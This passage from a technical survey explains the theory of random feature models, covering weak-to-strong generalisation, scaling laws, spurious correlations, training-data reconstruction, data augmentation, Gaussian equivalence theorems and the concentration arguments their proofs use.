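The argument requires the student to start at zero, and Medvedev and colleagues exempt pretrained students from the limit. The theorem shows that size alone can produce a gain, but it does not bound the gain in the experiment that motivated it, because the student in that experiment, GPT-4, was pretrained.

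The limit also depends on measuring squared error. Wu and Sahai study classification in a different linear model, where the teacher's labels are close to random guesses, and find conditions under which the student still classifies almost perfectly. Shrinkage helps explain why this is possible. A predictor equal to 0.01f* has a squared error of 0.98 but the correct sign everywhere.

### When the student gains little or nothing

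In Oliveira and Paquette's analysis, the gain disappears if the student trains long enough to copy g. It also disappears if the teacher has too few features to represent the target, in which case both errors stay of order 1.

Failure can be harder to notice when the target has several components. Suppose the target is mostly quadratic but has a degree-4 part with mean square c/d for some constant c, and the teacher again has d³ features. The teacher's error is only of order 1/d, but its labels omit almost all of the degree-4 part. The student cannot recover that part at any stopping time, so even the best student improves on the teacher by at most a constant factor.

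Even when the teacher can learn every component, the student may not achieve the full quadratic gain. With d⁵ features and a degree-4 part of mean square proportional to d^(−5), the teacher's error is of order d^(−3) and the best student's is of order d^(−5), rather than the d^(−6) of a full quadratic gain. By the time the student has learned the small degree-4 part, it has also copied some of the teacher's error. Oliveira and Paquette show that the student still improves on the teacher, over a range of stopping times, for every target whose components are all within the teacher's capacity.

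### Finite data and a badly tuned teacher

Real teachers also make errors because their data are noisy and limited. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a teacher on n noisy labels by ridge regression. The student then fits the teacher's predictions on fresh inputs, with its own width, sample size and penalty. The paper compares their scaling laws, meaning the powers of n at which the teacher's and student's errors fall.

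Suppose the kernel's eigenvalues fall like j^(−2), the squared coefficients of the target fall like j^(−3), and the teacher and student both have very many features. The best achievable error is then of order n^(−2/3). A teacher with a penalty of κ = 1/n (in the scaling of the kernel limit) fits roughly n directions using n samples, so the label noise does not average out and the teacher's error does not fall as n grows. A student trained only on the teacher's labels for n fresh inputs, with a penalty of order n^(1/3), keeps only about n^(1/3) of those directions, and its error falls at the optimal rate.

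But the teacher could have used the larger penalty itself, and Wu and colleagues find that a student never improves the scaling law of an optimally tuned teacher. When label noise dominates the teacher's error, the student gains by being more constrained than the teacher. With unlimited labels from the teacher, it must even have fewer features, the opposite of the size advantage in Medvedev and colleagues' model. When the teacher's bias dominates and the target is smooth enough, a student wider than its teacher can improve the scaling law, even if the teacher was trained on exact labels.

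The scaling laws come from a deterministic equivalent for the student's error, built on the one that Defilippis and colleagues derived for ordinary random feature regression. Wu and colleagues prove that the true error is close to this formula, but their bound on the gap is typically of order n^(−1/2), which is larger than the n^(−2/3) in the example. The evidence for that rate is therefore the formula itself and simulations that agree well with it, not a proof. The formula also tracked a student's error on MNIST's handwritten digits. Both teacher and student in that test were random feature models, so it supports using the formula on real inputs but not for trained networks.

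### Reliance on an irrelevant feature

A classifier trained on photographs in which boats usually appear against a blue background may learn to use the blue to identify boats. This correlation between background and label is spurious because the background predicts the label in the training data without determining it. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) worked out how strongly regression relies on such cues.

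They split each input into a core part x (the boat) and a spurious part y (the background). The label g depends only on x, but y is correlated with x. To measure reliance on y, they keep the background, replace the foreground with an unrelated one x̃, and compute

C = Cov(f(x̃, y), g).

If the model ignores the background, C is zero.

For linear regression with more samples than input dimensions and no penalty, C is zero on average over the label noise. A ridge penalty changes this because splitting a coefficient between two coordinates reduces the sum of squares being penalised. Two coefficients of 0.5 have a sum of squares of 0.5, compared with 1 for a single coefficient of 1, so the penalty favours moving some weight from a core coordinate to a spurious one that resembles it.

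The size of the effect is easy to compute when every core coordinate has one spurious partner, all coordinates have variance 1, and the correlation within each pair is ρ. For a linear target of unit length, Bombari and Mondelli's formula reduces to

C = τρ²/((1 + τ)² − ρ²),

where τ is the penalty after correcting for the randomness of the sample, as in Misiakiewicz and Montanari's ridge formula. With ρ = 0.8, C rises from zero to a maximum of 0.2 at τ = 0.6 and then falls again, because a very large penalty shrinks the whole prediction.

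Relying on the background often helps when the test data resemble the training data. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, given enough samples and uncorrelated core coordinates with variance 1, the penalty with the lowest test error lies in the range where C is still rising. Tuning the penalty on ordinary test data therefore selects a model that uses the spurious cue. That model does worse when backgrounds and foregrounds vary independently.

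Random features add a penalty of their own. Under the theorem's assumptions, the fitted model makes nearly the same prediction at a new input as linear ridge regression with penalty

(d/μ1²)(μ*² + λ/p),

where d counts all input coordinates, core and spurious. The μ*² term is the self-induced regularisation from the exact error curve. Earlier equivalences concerned only training and test error. Measuring C requires predictions on inputs with mismatched halves, so Bombari and Mondelli prove that the two predictors agree at individual inputs, including inputs from a different distribution.

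The activation now affects how much the model relies on the background. In one experiment with 800 input coordinates and 2,000 samples, the effective penalty at λ = 0, averaged over the samples, is about 0.05 for tanh and 0.005 for a nearly linear activation. In the paired example with ρ = 0.8, these penalties give C ≈ 0.09 and C ≈ 0.014, whereas linear regression without a penalty gives C = 0.

Bombari and Mondelli also trained a two-layer ReLU network on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks. The network's spurious correlation remained substantial when the penalty was close to zero, as it does in random feature models but not in linear regression. The agreement with random feature models is only qualitative. The test did not vary the network's activation, so it does not show that the same effective penalty caused the correlation in a network whose first layer was trained.

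The theory also gives a meaning to "simple" in the common claim that networks prefer simple cues. In one of the bounds on C, reliance can grow with the largest eigenvalue of the covariance of y, which is large when the background varies mainly in a few directions. When Bombari and Mondelli evened out this variation in the boat and truck images, both linear regression and random features relied less on the background.

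### Recovering the training data

A model with p > n features can store n labels. Storing the inputs as well requires many more, because each input consists of d numbers. Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2026), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, place the threshold for recovering the whole training set at

p ≫ dn.

The heuristic reason is that n inputs contain dn unknown numbers, and recovering them takes at least as many equations.

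They prove that if the features of n candidate inputs span the same subspace as the n training feature vectors, and p is large enough, then every candidate must be close to a training input. This requires a nonlinear activation. With linear features, x_1 + x_2 and x_1 − x_2 span the same subspace as x_1 and x_2, so the subspace does not identify the individual inputs. An odd or even activation also leaves the sign of each input undetermined.

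The theorem allows several candidates to be close to the same training input while other inputs are missed, and Iurada and colleagues rule this out only for n = 2. The theorem also assumes the subspace is known, but someone with access to the fitted model has only the coefficient vector, which is a single vector in that subspace. The evidence that this vector is enough is experimental.

In one experiment, Iurada and colleagues fitted ReLU random features to 100 colour photographs with d = 3,072. The training error reached zero once p exceeded 100, but the reconstruction error dropped only when p was of the order of dn, about 307,000. At ten times that width, all the recovered images closely resembled the originals. Iurada and colleagues report that reconstruction also works for two-layer networks and deep residual networks with all weights trained, so this effect has more direct support than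 the others.

At p = dn the model has d features per sample. This is far beyond the double descent peak, and the test error has almost levelled off. A developer who watched only the test error could not tell that the model had begun to reveal its training inputs.

### Data augmentation as a penalty

Practitioners often enlarge a training set with altered copies of its examples, such as rotated or noisy images. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (Morisset, Durmus and Hardy, 2026) derives a formula for the resulting test error. Averaging the squared loss over the random alterations adds a term aᵀΛa, where a is the coefficient vector and Λ is the average covariance of the features under the alterations. Augmentation therefore penalises a combination of features more heavily the more it changes when the input is altered. In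 linear regression, adding independent noise of variance s² to every input coordinate gives Λ = s²I, an ordinary ridge penalty. Other alterations also shift the average features, and possibly the labels, which can introduce bias. In the paper's experiments on synthetic Gaussian data, augmentation could greatly reduce the variance over a wide range of ridge penalties, and stronger augmentation did not always increase the bias. The formula covers any network with frozen or random hidden layers and a trained linear output, but it does not describe how augmentation changes features during training.

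### Shared assumptions

All these results assume independent inputs, fixed features and a linear output fitted with squared loss. Most also assume light-tailed data and smooth features, which keep random quantities close to their averages.

| Result | Inputs | Activation or features | Sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic gain for the student | Uniform on a sphere; Gaussian replacement assumed | ReLU, or another activation that contains the target's degree | Unlimited data, infinitely wide student |
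| Better scaling law for the student | Quadratic functions of the features concentrate | Any that meet this condition | Finite n and p, positive penalty |
| Spurious correlations with random features | Lipschitz functions of the input concentrate | Odd, nonlinear, Lipschitz, μ1 ≠ 0 | n proportional to d, p well above n |
| Data reconstruction | Sub-Gaussian, length √d | Lipschitz with Lipschitz derivative, μ0 = 0, μ1 ≠ 0, no quadratic part, both odd and even higher parts | n at most of order d, p well above dn |
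| Data augmentation | Lipschitz functions of the input concentrate | Lipschitz feature map | p at most proportional to n |

The theorems on spurious correlations and reconstruction exclude the ReLU, which is not odd and has a kink and a nonzero mean. But both papers include experiments with ReLU networks or features, and describe their theorems as likely to extend to more activations. The requirement that the first layer stays random is harder to relax, because every formula either uses the distribution of that layer's weights or treats the feature map as given.

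### The same effect with a different cause

Trained networks may produce these effects through a different mechanism than random feature models do. The clearest case is weak-to-strong generalisation. Researchers have proved that it can also occur when the student learns its features, but the mechanism is different.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) uses a linear convolutional network as the teacher and a two-layer ReLU convolutional network as the student. The student trains its first layer and keeps its second fixed, the reverse of a random feature model. Each input has two patches that carry signals about the label and one that contains only noise. Easy signals point in a consistent direction for each label, while hard signals can appear with either sign, so a linear model's responses to them cancel out. The teacher therefore does no better than chance on inputs whose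 signals are all hard.

In Oh and colleagues' model, some inputs contain both an easy signal and a hard one that the teacher cannot represent. The teacher labels these inputs correctly because of the easy signal, and the student uses the correct labels to learn the hard signal, with separate filters for the hard signal's two signs. The student can then classify inputs on which the teacher guesses. By contrast, a random feature student cannot recover a component missing from its teacher's labels, although it can remove the random part of the teacher's error.

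In the simulation, 30 per cent of inputs had only hard signals, and the teacher's accuracy was 85.1 per cent, about what it would score by guessing on those inputs and getting the rest right. A student trained on 75 examples labelled by the teacher did no better than the teacher. With 2,000 examples, the student fitted all the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones, and still did better than the teacher on new inputs. With 20,000, it became almost perfect early in training, then got worse as it began to fit the wrong labels.

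The evidence from real images is weaker. Oh and colleagues paired handwritten digits, dimmed some of them to create hard signals, and had the models classify the digits as odd or even. With 1,000 examples, the student scored 88.3 per cent and its teacher 85.9, but with 2,500 examples the gain was only 0.7 points. The student's scores had standard deviations of 1 to 4 points over five runs.

Early stopping does not distinguish the two mechanisms. Burns and colleagues found that it helped on reward modelling and some language tasks, but it could help a random feature student by stopping it before it copies its teacher's errors, or a feature-learning student by stopping it before it fits the wrong labels. A more informative test is the student's accuracy on inputs where the teacher does no better than chance because it cannot represent the relevant pattern. A large gain on those inputs would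 suggest feature learning or knowledge from pretraining, since a random feature student that starts from zero cannot achieve it.

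## When nonlinear features can be replaced by Gaussian ones

The exact error curve for ridge regression depends on the activation only through the numbers μ1 and μ*. Theorists explain this with a broader claim, called Gaussian equivalence, that replacing the nonlinear features with Gaussian vectors of the same mean and covariance leaves training and test error unchanged in the limit. If the claim holds, tools for analysing Gaussian data also apply to random feature models. But the equivalent Gaussian model is linear in the input, so the claim also implies a limit on what the original model can learn.

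### The Gaussian model and its covariance

Let the inputs x be standard Gaussian, and let the p × d matrix W have the weight vectors, each of length 1, as its rows. The features of one input form the vector σ(Wx). The Gaussian model replaces this vector with

μ0·1 + μ1·Wx + μ*·z,

where 1 is the vector of ones and z is a vector of p independent standard Gaussian numbers. Each sample has its own z, which is independent of x. The constant and linear parts of the features stay as they were, and noise of the right variance takes the place of everything above linear.

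To compare the covariances, expand the activation in Hermite polynomials h_k, scaled to have mean square 1:

σ(u) = μ0 + μ1u + μ2h_2(u) + μ3h_3(u) + …,

so that μ*² = μ2² + μ3² + …. If u and v are standard Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the mean of h_k(u)h_l(v) is ρ^k when k = l and zero otherwise. The correlation between the weighted sums ⟨w_i, x⟩ and ⟨w_j, x⟩ is ρ = ⟨w_i, w_j⟩. The covariance of features i and j is therefore

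μ1²ρ + μ2²ρ² + μ3²ρ³ + ….

In the Gaussian model, the covariance between features i and j is μ1²ρ for i ≠ j and μ1² + μ*² for i = j. The diagonal entries equal those of the nonlinear features, because ρ = 1 there and the nonlinear features' covariance series in powers of ρ adds up to μ1² + μ*². Off the diagonal, the Gaussian model omits the terms from ρ² onwards. Two random weight vectors in 1,000 dimensions typically have a ρ of about 0.03 in absolute value. For the ReLU, the linear term is then about 0.008 and the quadratic term about 0.00008, a hundred times smaller.

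Small entries can still add up, since there are about p² of them. The cubic terms are of order d^(−3/2), and the largest eigenvalue of a matrix is at most the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so their largest eigenvalue is at most of order p·d^(−3/2). When p is proportional to d, this is of order 1/√d, which vanishes as d grows. The quadratic terms are larger and all positive. Their average is μ2²/d, and a p × p matrix filled with that number has an eigenvalue of μ2²p/d, which does not vanish. This eigenvalue affects only one direction, in which all features rise and fall together as the length of x fluctuates. The effect disappears if the inputs lie on a sphere, where the length is constant, or if the activation is odd (σ(−u) = −σ(u)), because then μ2 = 0.

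The rest of the quadratic part is negligible as long as p is much smaller than d². When n and p grow like d², this remainder can no longer be treated as independent noise, and *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) uses a different replacement.

### A nonlinear model that performs like a noisy linear one

With coefficients a, the Gaussian model predicts

μ0Σa_j + μ1⟨Wᵀa, x⟩ + μ*⟨a, z⟩.

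On a fresh input the noise z is independent of the target, so the test error is

E(f*(x) − μ0Σa_j − μ1⟨Wᵀa, x⟩)² + μ*²‖a‖².

The expectation is the error of a linear predictor, and the added term acts as a ridge penalty. This explains why the exact error curve shows self-induced regularisation and an error F*² that never goes away.

In the real model, the nonlinear part of the features is a deterministic function of x and contains information about nonlinear targets. Gaussian equivalence implies that a regression with n and p proportional to d cannot use this information, but the nonlinear part still helps fit the training labels. The linear part μ1Wx varies in only d directions, so on its own it could not fit many more than d arbitrary labels exactly. Adding the Gaussian noise that replaces the nonlinear part raises this limit to p.

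For a single-index target g(⟨u, x⟩), with u of length 1 and μ0 = 0, the test error depends on the fitted coefficients a only through two numbers, v and b. The prediction is Gaussian with variance v = μ1²‖Wᵀa‖² + μ*²‖a‖², and its covariance with ⟨u, x⟩ is b = μ1⟨u, Wᵀa⟩. A model that uses the sign of its output to predict the sign of ⟨u, x⟩ errs with probability arccos(b/√v)/π, which is 20.5 per cent when b/√v = 0.8.

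### Hu and Lu's theorem

Mei and Montanari's proof relies on the explicit solution of ridge regression. Other losses have no such solution, including the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yf(x))), which is common in classification. According to the historical review in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022), researchers had shown heuristically that the equivalence extends to such losses before anyone proved it. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, gave a proof under these assumptions:

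- The inputs are independent standard Gaussian vectors.
- The numbers n, p and d grow with fixed ratios.
- The labels are a function of ⟨u, x⟩ for a fixed vector u of length 1, and the function grows no faster than a polynomial.
- The loss is non-negative, convex in the prediction and three times differentiable, with bounds on its derivatives. The squared and logistic losses both qualify.
- The penalty is a sum over the coefficients of a strongly convex function (one whose curvature never falls below a positive constant) with a bounded third derivative. A ridge penalty qualifies.
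- The activation is odd, and its first three derivatives are bounded, as for tanh.
- The weight vectors are independent Gaussian vectors with variance 1/d per coordinate, so their lengths are close to 1.

Under these assumptions, if the training error of one model (the minimum of the whole objective, including the penalty) tends to a constant, the training error of the other tends to the same constant. The test errors also share a limit if the Gaussian model satisfies a further condition on how its training error responds to small changes in the objective. This condition involves only Gaussian data, so one can check it with existing methods.

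### Swapping one sample at a time

The feature vector σ(Wx) as a whole does not look Gaussian. When p > d, the feature vectors lie on a d-dimensional curved surface in p-dimensional space, and a Gaussian vector with independent noise in every coordinate almost never lies on that surface. The proof therefore has to show that this difference does not affect the fit.

Hu and Lu start from the training set with nonlinear features and replace its n samples with their Gaussian counterparts one at a time. This is Lindeberg's method, originally used to prove the central limit theorem. Each swap must change the training error, divided by p, by much less than 1/n on average, so that the total change is negligible. The proof bounds the change per swap by p^(−3/2) times a power of log p. Since n is proportional to p, the total change is at most of order 1/√p, up to logarithmic factors.

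To bound a single swap, take the moment when samples 1 to k − 1 have Gaussian features and samples k + 1 to n still have nonlinear ones. Fit the model without sample k, and let t be its prediction for that sample. Adding sample k raises the minimum of the objective by approximately

min over s of ℓ(s; y_k) + (s − t)²/(2γ),

where ℓ is the loss and s is the prediction after the refit. The number γ measures how easily the fit can bend towards the new sample, given the curvature of the objective. For the loss ½(s − y)², the minimum is (t − y)²/(2(1 + γ)), so the refit reduces the loss on the new sample and pays for this elsewhere. In high dimension γ hardly fluctuates and has nearly the same value for nonlinear and Gaussian features. The two versions of sample k can therefore affect the training error differently only through the joint distribution of t and the label y_k.

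A central limit theorem shows that this distribution is nearly the same in both cases. The prediction t is a sum of p feature values with coefficients that do not depend on sample k. The weight vectors are almost orthogonal, so the features are only weakly correlated, and the sum is nearly Gaussian provided no coefficient dominates. Hu and Lu prove this with Stein's method, which bounds the distance from a Gaussian distribution and allows for weak dependence. Their error bound is proportional to the largest coefficient. One of the harder parts of the proof is showing that every fitted coefficient stays below 1/√p times a power of log p.

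Leaving out sample k is essential because the full fit adapts to its training samples, which makes its predictions for them non-Gaussian, even in the limit. Hu and Lu plotted these predictions for a logistic regression on tanh features with d = 600, p = 900 and n = 1,800. The histograms differed visibly from a Gaussian curve, and the difference grew as the penalty shrank.

The test error requires one more step, because equal training errors do not imply equal coefficients. The proof adds τ1v + τ2b, suitably scaled, to the training objective, where v and b are the two numbers that determine the test error. At τ1 = τ2 = 0, the derivatives of the minimum with respect to τ1 and τ2 are the values of v and b for the fitted model. The swapping argument applies to every small τ1 and τ2, so the two models have the same minima and therefore the same derivatives. The further condition on the Gaussian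 model guarantees that these derivatives exist in the limit.

### Simulations and the limits of the proof

Hu and Lu compared the nonlinear and Gaussian models at d = 200 and n = 600 for a range of p, averaging over 100 independent trials. One experiment was a regression with a linear target, squared loss and ReLU features, and the other was a classification with logistic loss and tanh features. In both, the two models had very close training and test errors, which matched the theoretical curves for Gaussian features. The theorem does not cover the ReLU, which is neither odd nor smooth. The close match for ReLU features suggests that oddness and smoothness are needed more for the proof than for the result to hold, at least for Gaussian inputs and a linear target.

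Hu and Lu call the requirement that the activation be odd a limitation of their results, and they expect the equivalence to hold more widely. They sketch a way to remove this condition by subtracting μ0 from every feature, fixing the sum of the coefficients, and minimising over that sum at the end. The difficulty is showing that the equivalence holds for all values of the sum at once. For losses with a kink, such as the hinge loss, they propose smoothing the kink by an amount that shrinks slowly as p grows, although this makes convergence slower.

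They also acknowledge the Gaussian weights as a limitation, but expect sub-Gaussian weights to need only some extra effort. Most of the proof already works for any fixed weight matrix W whose rows are nearly orthogonal and whose largest singular value is moderate. Only the bound on the largest coefficient uses the randomness of W, and whether it holds for fixed matrices was an open problem. *One-Bit Quantization for Random Features Models* (2025) uses the fact that the rows are also nearly orthogonal, with high probability, when the weights take only two values (±1 after scaling).

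The assumption of Gaussian inputs is probably the most serious restriction for anyone who wants to apply the theorem to real data. The paper does not list it among the assumptions to relax, and the simulations do not test it.

### Saeed and Montanari's condition

The swapping proof needs a strongly convex objective to bound how far the fitted coefficients move at each swap. In a non-convex problem, a small change to the data can move the minimiser far away. Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, avoid this problem by tracking only the minimum value of the objective. They mix the two kinds of features gradually, using sin(t) times the nonlinear features plus cos(t) times the Gaussian ones, as t goes from 0 to π/2. They also replace the minimum value with a smooth approximation, an average over coefficient vectors that gives most of the weight to those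 with low error. They then bound how much this average changes along the path.

Their central condition concerns the coefficient vectors that the fit can choose. Let φ(x) be the feature vector of an input and g a Gaussian vector with matching mean and covariance. A set S of coefficient vectors is a "domain of Gaussianity" if

sup over a in S of |E[ψ(⟨a, φ(x)⟩)] − E[ψ(⟨a, g⟩)]| → 0

for every bounded Lipschitz function ψ. (The definition also requires S to be convex and symmetric about zero.) In words, the predictions on a fresh input look Gaussian for every coefficient vector in the set. If the features are sub-Gaussian and the fit chooses its coefficients from such a set, the minimum training error has the same limit for both kinds of features.

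For random features, a suitable set consists of all coefficient vectors with length at most R and no coefficient larger than R·p^(−α), for any fixed α > 0. The Gaussian replacement can fail for vectors outside this set. For example, if a_1 = 1 and all other coefficients are zero, the prediction with tanh features is tanh(⟨w_1, x⟩), which always lies between −1 and 1 and so is not Gaussian.

An example from the paper shows why the condition is essentially necessary. Let the features be p independent coin flips with values ±1, and let the coefficient vector a have length 1. Let the loss at prediction s be |1 − |s|| for |s| ≤ 2 and 1 otherwise, so that it is zero only when s is 1 or −1. Putting all the weight on one coordinate makes every prediction 1 or −1, so the training error is zero. With Gaussian features, every prediction is standard Gaussian and the expected loss is about 0.52 for every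 a. Given enough samples per feature, the minimum training error then stays above a positive constant. The coin flips have the right mean and covariance and are sub-Gaussian, but this loss is minimised by a coefficient vector whose predictions are discrete rather than approximately Gaussian.

For random features the new theorem relaxes most of the conditions on the fit, in exchange for an explicit restriction on the coefficients.

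| | Hu and Lu | Saeed and Montanari |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Standard Gaussian | Standard Gaussian |
| Weight vectors | Gaussian | Uniform on the unit sphere |
| Activation | Odd, three bounded derivatives | μ0 = 0, three bounded derivatives |
| Loss | Convex, three times differentiable | May be non-convex; locally Lipschitz with polynomial growth |
| Penalty | Strongly convex | Locally Lipschitz; may be zero |
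| Coefficients | Unrestricted | Bounded length, none too large |

Saeed and Montanari no longer need the activation to be odd, because they compare the nonlinear features with Gaussian vectors that have exactly the same covariance. The approximation built from μ1 and μ* leaves out a quadratic term, which the exact covariance includes. Softplus, log(1 + e^u), meets their assumptions once its mean is subtracted. The ReLU still does not, because it is not differentiable at zero.

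The restriction on the coefficients would limit the result if fitted models violated it. Saeed and Montanari prove that if an unpenalised model with p > (1 + δ)n, for some fixed δ > 0, has a minimiser of bounded length, then it has one that satisfies the restriction. Among the coefficient vectors that make the same predictions on the training set, the shortest spreads its weight over many features. They apply this to a network with two hidden layers in which the first layer is random, the output layer is fixed and only the weights between the hidden layers are trained. For logistic loss and a bounded second activation, the network's training error tends to zero with nonlinear features if and only if it does with Gaussian ones.

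The simulations used n = 200, d = 100, tanh features and a model whose output also passes through a tanh, which makes the fitting problem non-convex. Averaged over 100 runs, training and test errors agreed closely with those of the Gaussian model. The fitted coefficients also satisfied the condition, although the fitting procedure did not enforce it.

Equal training errors do not by themselves imply equal test errors. The test errors are also equal if, for instance, every coefficient vector with nearly minimal training error in the Gaussian model has nearly the same test error. This condition often fails in overparametrised models, because many vectors fit the data perfectly and some predict much better than others. For such cases, Saeed and Montanari prove the weaker result that, if the limits in the Gaussian model behave continuously, the lowest and highest test errors among the vectors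 that fit the data are the same for both kinds of features. For a non-convex loss, this does not show which of these vectors gradient descent finds.

The same paper has a theorem for the neural tangent features of lazy training, where n is proportional to the number of features and is therefore of order d². The theorem assumes E[σ′(G)] = 0 and E[Gσ′(G)] = 0, so the activation can have no linear or quadratic part. This excludes ReLU and tanh. Saeed and Montanari chose these conditions to simplify the proof, and their simulation with tanh still agreed well with the Gaussian model.

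### Several random layers

A deep random feature model passes the input through several random layers and trains only the output coefficients. Applying the Gaussian replacement at each layer suggests that the whole stack behaves like a deep linear network with fresh noise added at every layer. If the weights in each layer have rows of length about 1, and Ω_ℓ is the covariance of the features in layer ℓ, then

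Ω_(ℓ+1) ≈ μ1²WΩ_ℓWᵀ + μ*²I.

Here W is the weight matrix of layer ℓ + 1, and μ1 and μ* depend on the variance of the sums that reach this layer. (If that variance r is not 1, μ1 stands for E[ξσ(ξ)]/r, where ξ is Gaussian with variance r.)

Adding random layers therefore weakens the linear signal. For the activation erf, 91.4 per cent of a feature's variance is linear when the incoming sum has variance 1. If the weights are rescaled to keep that variance at 1 in every layer, the share that is linear in the original input falls to about 64 per cent after five layers and 41 per cent after ten, and the lost share becomes noise. More random layers do not help such a model learn nonlinear targets in the proportional regime.

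In *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning*, Schröder, Cui and colleagues (2023) proved part of this equivalence for ridge regression with Lipschitz activations that have mean zero at each layer, such as a ReLU with its mean subtracted. Their theorem assumes that the target is a linear combination of the model's own last-layer features, plus noise, which rules out any mismatch between model and target. For other targets and other convex losses, the equivalence is a conjecture. They tested it with ridge and logistic regression in 1,000 dimensions, using targets with zero or one hidden layer, and found excellent agreement. The recursion for Ω_ℓ is also heuristic.

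The noise also affects the two peaks that Bodin and Macris found in the test error as a function of n. One peak occurs at n = d, where the linear signal can only just fit the labels. The other occurs when n equals the width of the last layer, where the noise can only just fit them. More noise lowers the first peak and raises the second. Schröder and colleagues computed the curves for one to six hidden layers of width 4d. With tanh, adding layers raised the peak at n = d and lowered the one at n = 4d. Tanh shrinks its inputs, so later layers receive smaller sums. Tanh is almost linear on these smaller sums, so the later layers add less noise. With a linear function clipped at ±2.2, the noise grew with depth and the effect on both peaks was reversed.

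Bosch, Panahi and Hassibi (2023), in *Precise Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Random Feature Models*, prove the equivalence differently, by holding the inputs fixed and using the randomness of the weights. They replace one feature at a time across all samples, instead of one sample at a time across all features. The inputs only have to be "regular", so they need not be Gaussian or even random. Regular means that their squared lengths are close to d; the inner product of any two, divided by d, is at most of order 1/√n up to logarithms; and the data matrix has no unusually large singular value. The activation must again be odd, and the penalty strongly convex and smooth.

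This formulation suits deep models. Bosch and colleagues prove that if the inputs to a random layer are regular, its outputs are too, with probability at least 1 − n^(−10), so they can replace the layers with their Gaussian versions one by one. Regularity is still a strong condition on data. Two photographs of similar scenes usually have a large inner product even after the average image is subtracted, which violates regularity in any high dimension.

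All these results assume that weights within a layer are independent, but training makes them correlated. *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features* (2024) extends the error formulas to deep networks with random but correlated weights. It builds on an earlier finding that, for some tasks, a network can perform comparably when random weights with the same covariances replace its trained ones. For those tasks, a random feature model with the trained network's weight covariances may approximate that network better than one with independent weights.

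## What sub-Gaussian features and Lipschitz activations do in the proofs

Most theorems about random features assume light-tailed inputs, usually Gaussian or spherical, and a Lipschitz activation. Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so it matters whether the results need them or only the proofs do. Finding where a proof uses each condition partly answers this question and shows why many papers assume more about their inputs than sub-Gaussian tails.

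### Concentration passes from inputs to features

Let W be the p × d matrix of first-layer weights, and let a be a vector of length 1. The combination g(x) = ⟨a, σ(Wx)⟩ satisfies

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ ‖σ(Wx) − σ(Wx′)‖ ≤ L‖W(x − x′)‖ ≤ L‖W‖ · ‖x − x′‖,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of σ and ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. Every unit combination of the features is therefore a Lipschitz function of the input, with constant L‖W‖. If Lipschitz functions of the input concentrate, so do these combinations.

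The ReLU has L = 1. If the entries of W are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, then ‖W‖ is about 1 + √(p/d), which is 3 when p = 4d. (Hu and Lu use a cruder bound, here 5, which ‖W‖ exceeds only with probability exponentially small in p.) For standard Gaussian inputs this gives

P(|g(x) − E[g(x)]| > t) ≤ 2exp(−t²/18).

When d = 1,000 and p = 4,000, the combination with equal coefficients 1/√p has a mean of about 25, and the chance that it deviates from this mean by more than 10 is below 0.8 per cent. The same bound holds for deviations in the length of the feature vector, which is about 45. The bound is loose because it allows for a variance of 9, while the largest variance of any unit combination is about 2.3. But it does not get worse as d grows, which is the property the proofs mainly use.

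The argument can be repeated layer by layer. Each further ReLU layer of the same width multiplies the constant by about 2, so the constant for three layers is about 12. *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features* assumes that Lipschitz functions of the whole feature matrix concentrate, and notes that this holds if the features are Lipschitz functions of Gaussian vectors. The inputs can also be Lipschitz functions of Gaussian noise, which is why Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, say their theory covers images from generative adversarial networks, which turn random noise into pictures.

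The transfer weakens when p grows faster than d. At p = d² the constant is about √d, and the bound no longer rules out large fluctuations in a linear combination of the features with unit-norm coefficients.

Some proofs take the randomness from the weights instead. Louart, Liao and Couillet (2017), in *A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks*, hold the training inputs fixed. Column z_j of the feature matrix Z, which lists the values of feature j on all n training inputs, is then a Lipschitz function of the weight vector w_j, so it concentrates if w_j does. They assume that each weight is a Lipschitz function of a Gaussian variable, which allows Gaussian and uniform weights. They call this assumption "subgaussian", but it is stricter than that. For example, it excludes coin flips, which are sub-Gaussian, because a continuous function of a Gaussian variable cannot take exactly two values.

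### Quadratic forms and the leave-one-out step

Ridge regression depends on the features through the inverse of a matrix, and every feature affects every entry of that inverse. With γ = λ/n, Louart and colleagues study

Q = (ZZᵀ/n + γI)⁻¹.

The training error is γ²yᵀQ²y/n, so the main task is to find the average of Q. Let Q_j be the same matrix computed without feature j. A standard identity gives

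Qz_j = Q_j z_j / (1 + z_jᵀQ_j z_j/n).

The weight vectors are independent, so z_j is independent of Q_j. But the denominator is still random and differs from feature to feature, so the proof has to replace the quadratic form z_jᵀQ_j z_j/n with a constant. The natural candidate is Tr(K_n Q_j)/n, because the average of z_j z_jᵀ over the weights is the kernel table K_n.

The Hanson–Wright inequality justifies the replacement. Its classical version covers vectors with independent sub-Gaussian coordinates, but the coordinates of z_j all depend on the same weight vector. Adamczak proved a version for dependent coordinates in *A note on the Hanson-Wright inequality for random vectors with dependencies* (2014). Let X be a random vector with mean zero, and suppose that every convex function of X with Lipschitz constant 1 deviates from its mean by more than t with probability at most 2exp(−t²/S²).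 Then for any fixed matrix A,

P(|XᵀAX − E[XᵀAX]| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−(1/C) min{t²/(S²‖A‖_F²‖Cov X‖), t/(S²‖A‖)}).

Here C is a universal constant, ‖A‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of A, and the other norms are largest singular values. In the leave-one-out step, A is Q_j/n, so ‖A‖ is at most 1/(γn) and ‖A‖_F² is at most 1/(γ²n). If the penalty γ is fixed and S and Cov X are bounded, the quadratic form is within order 1/√n of its mean.

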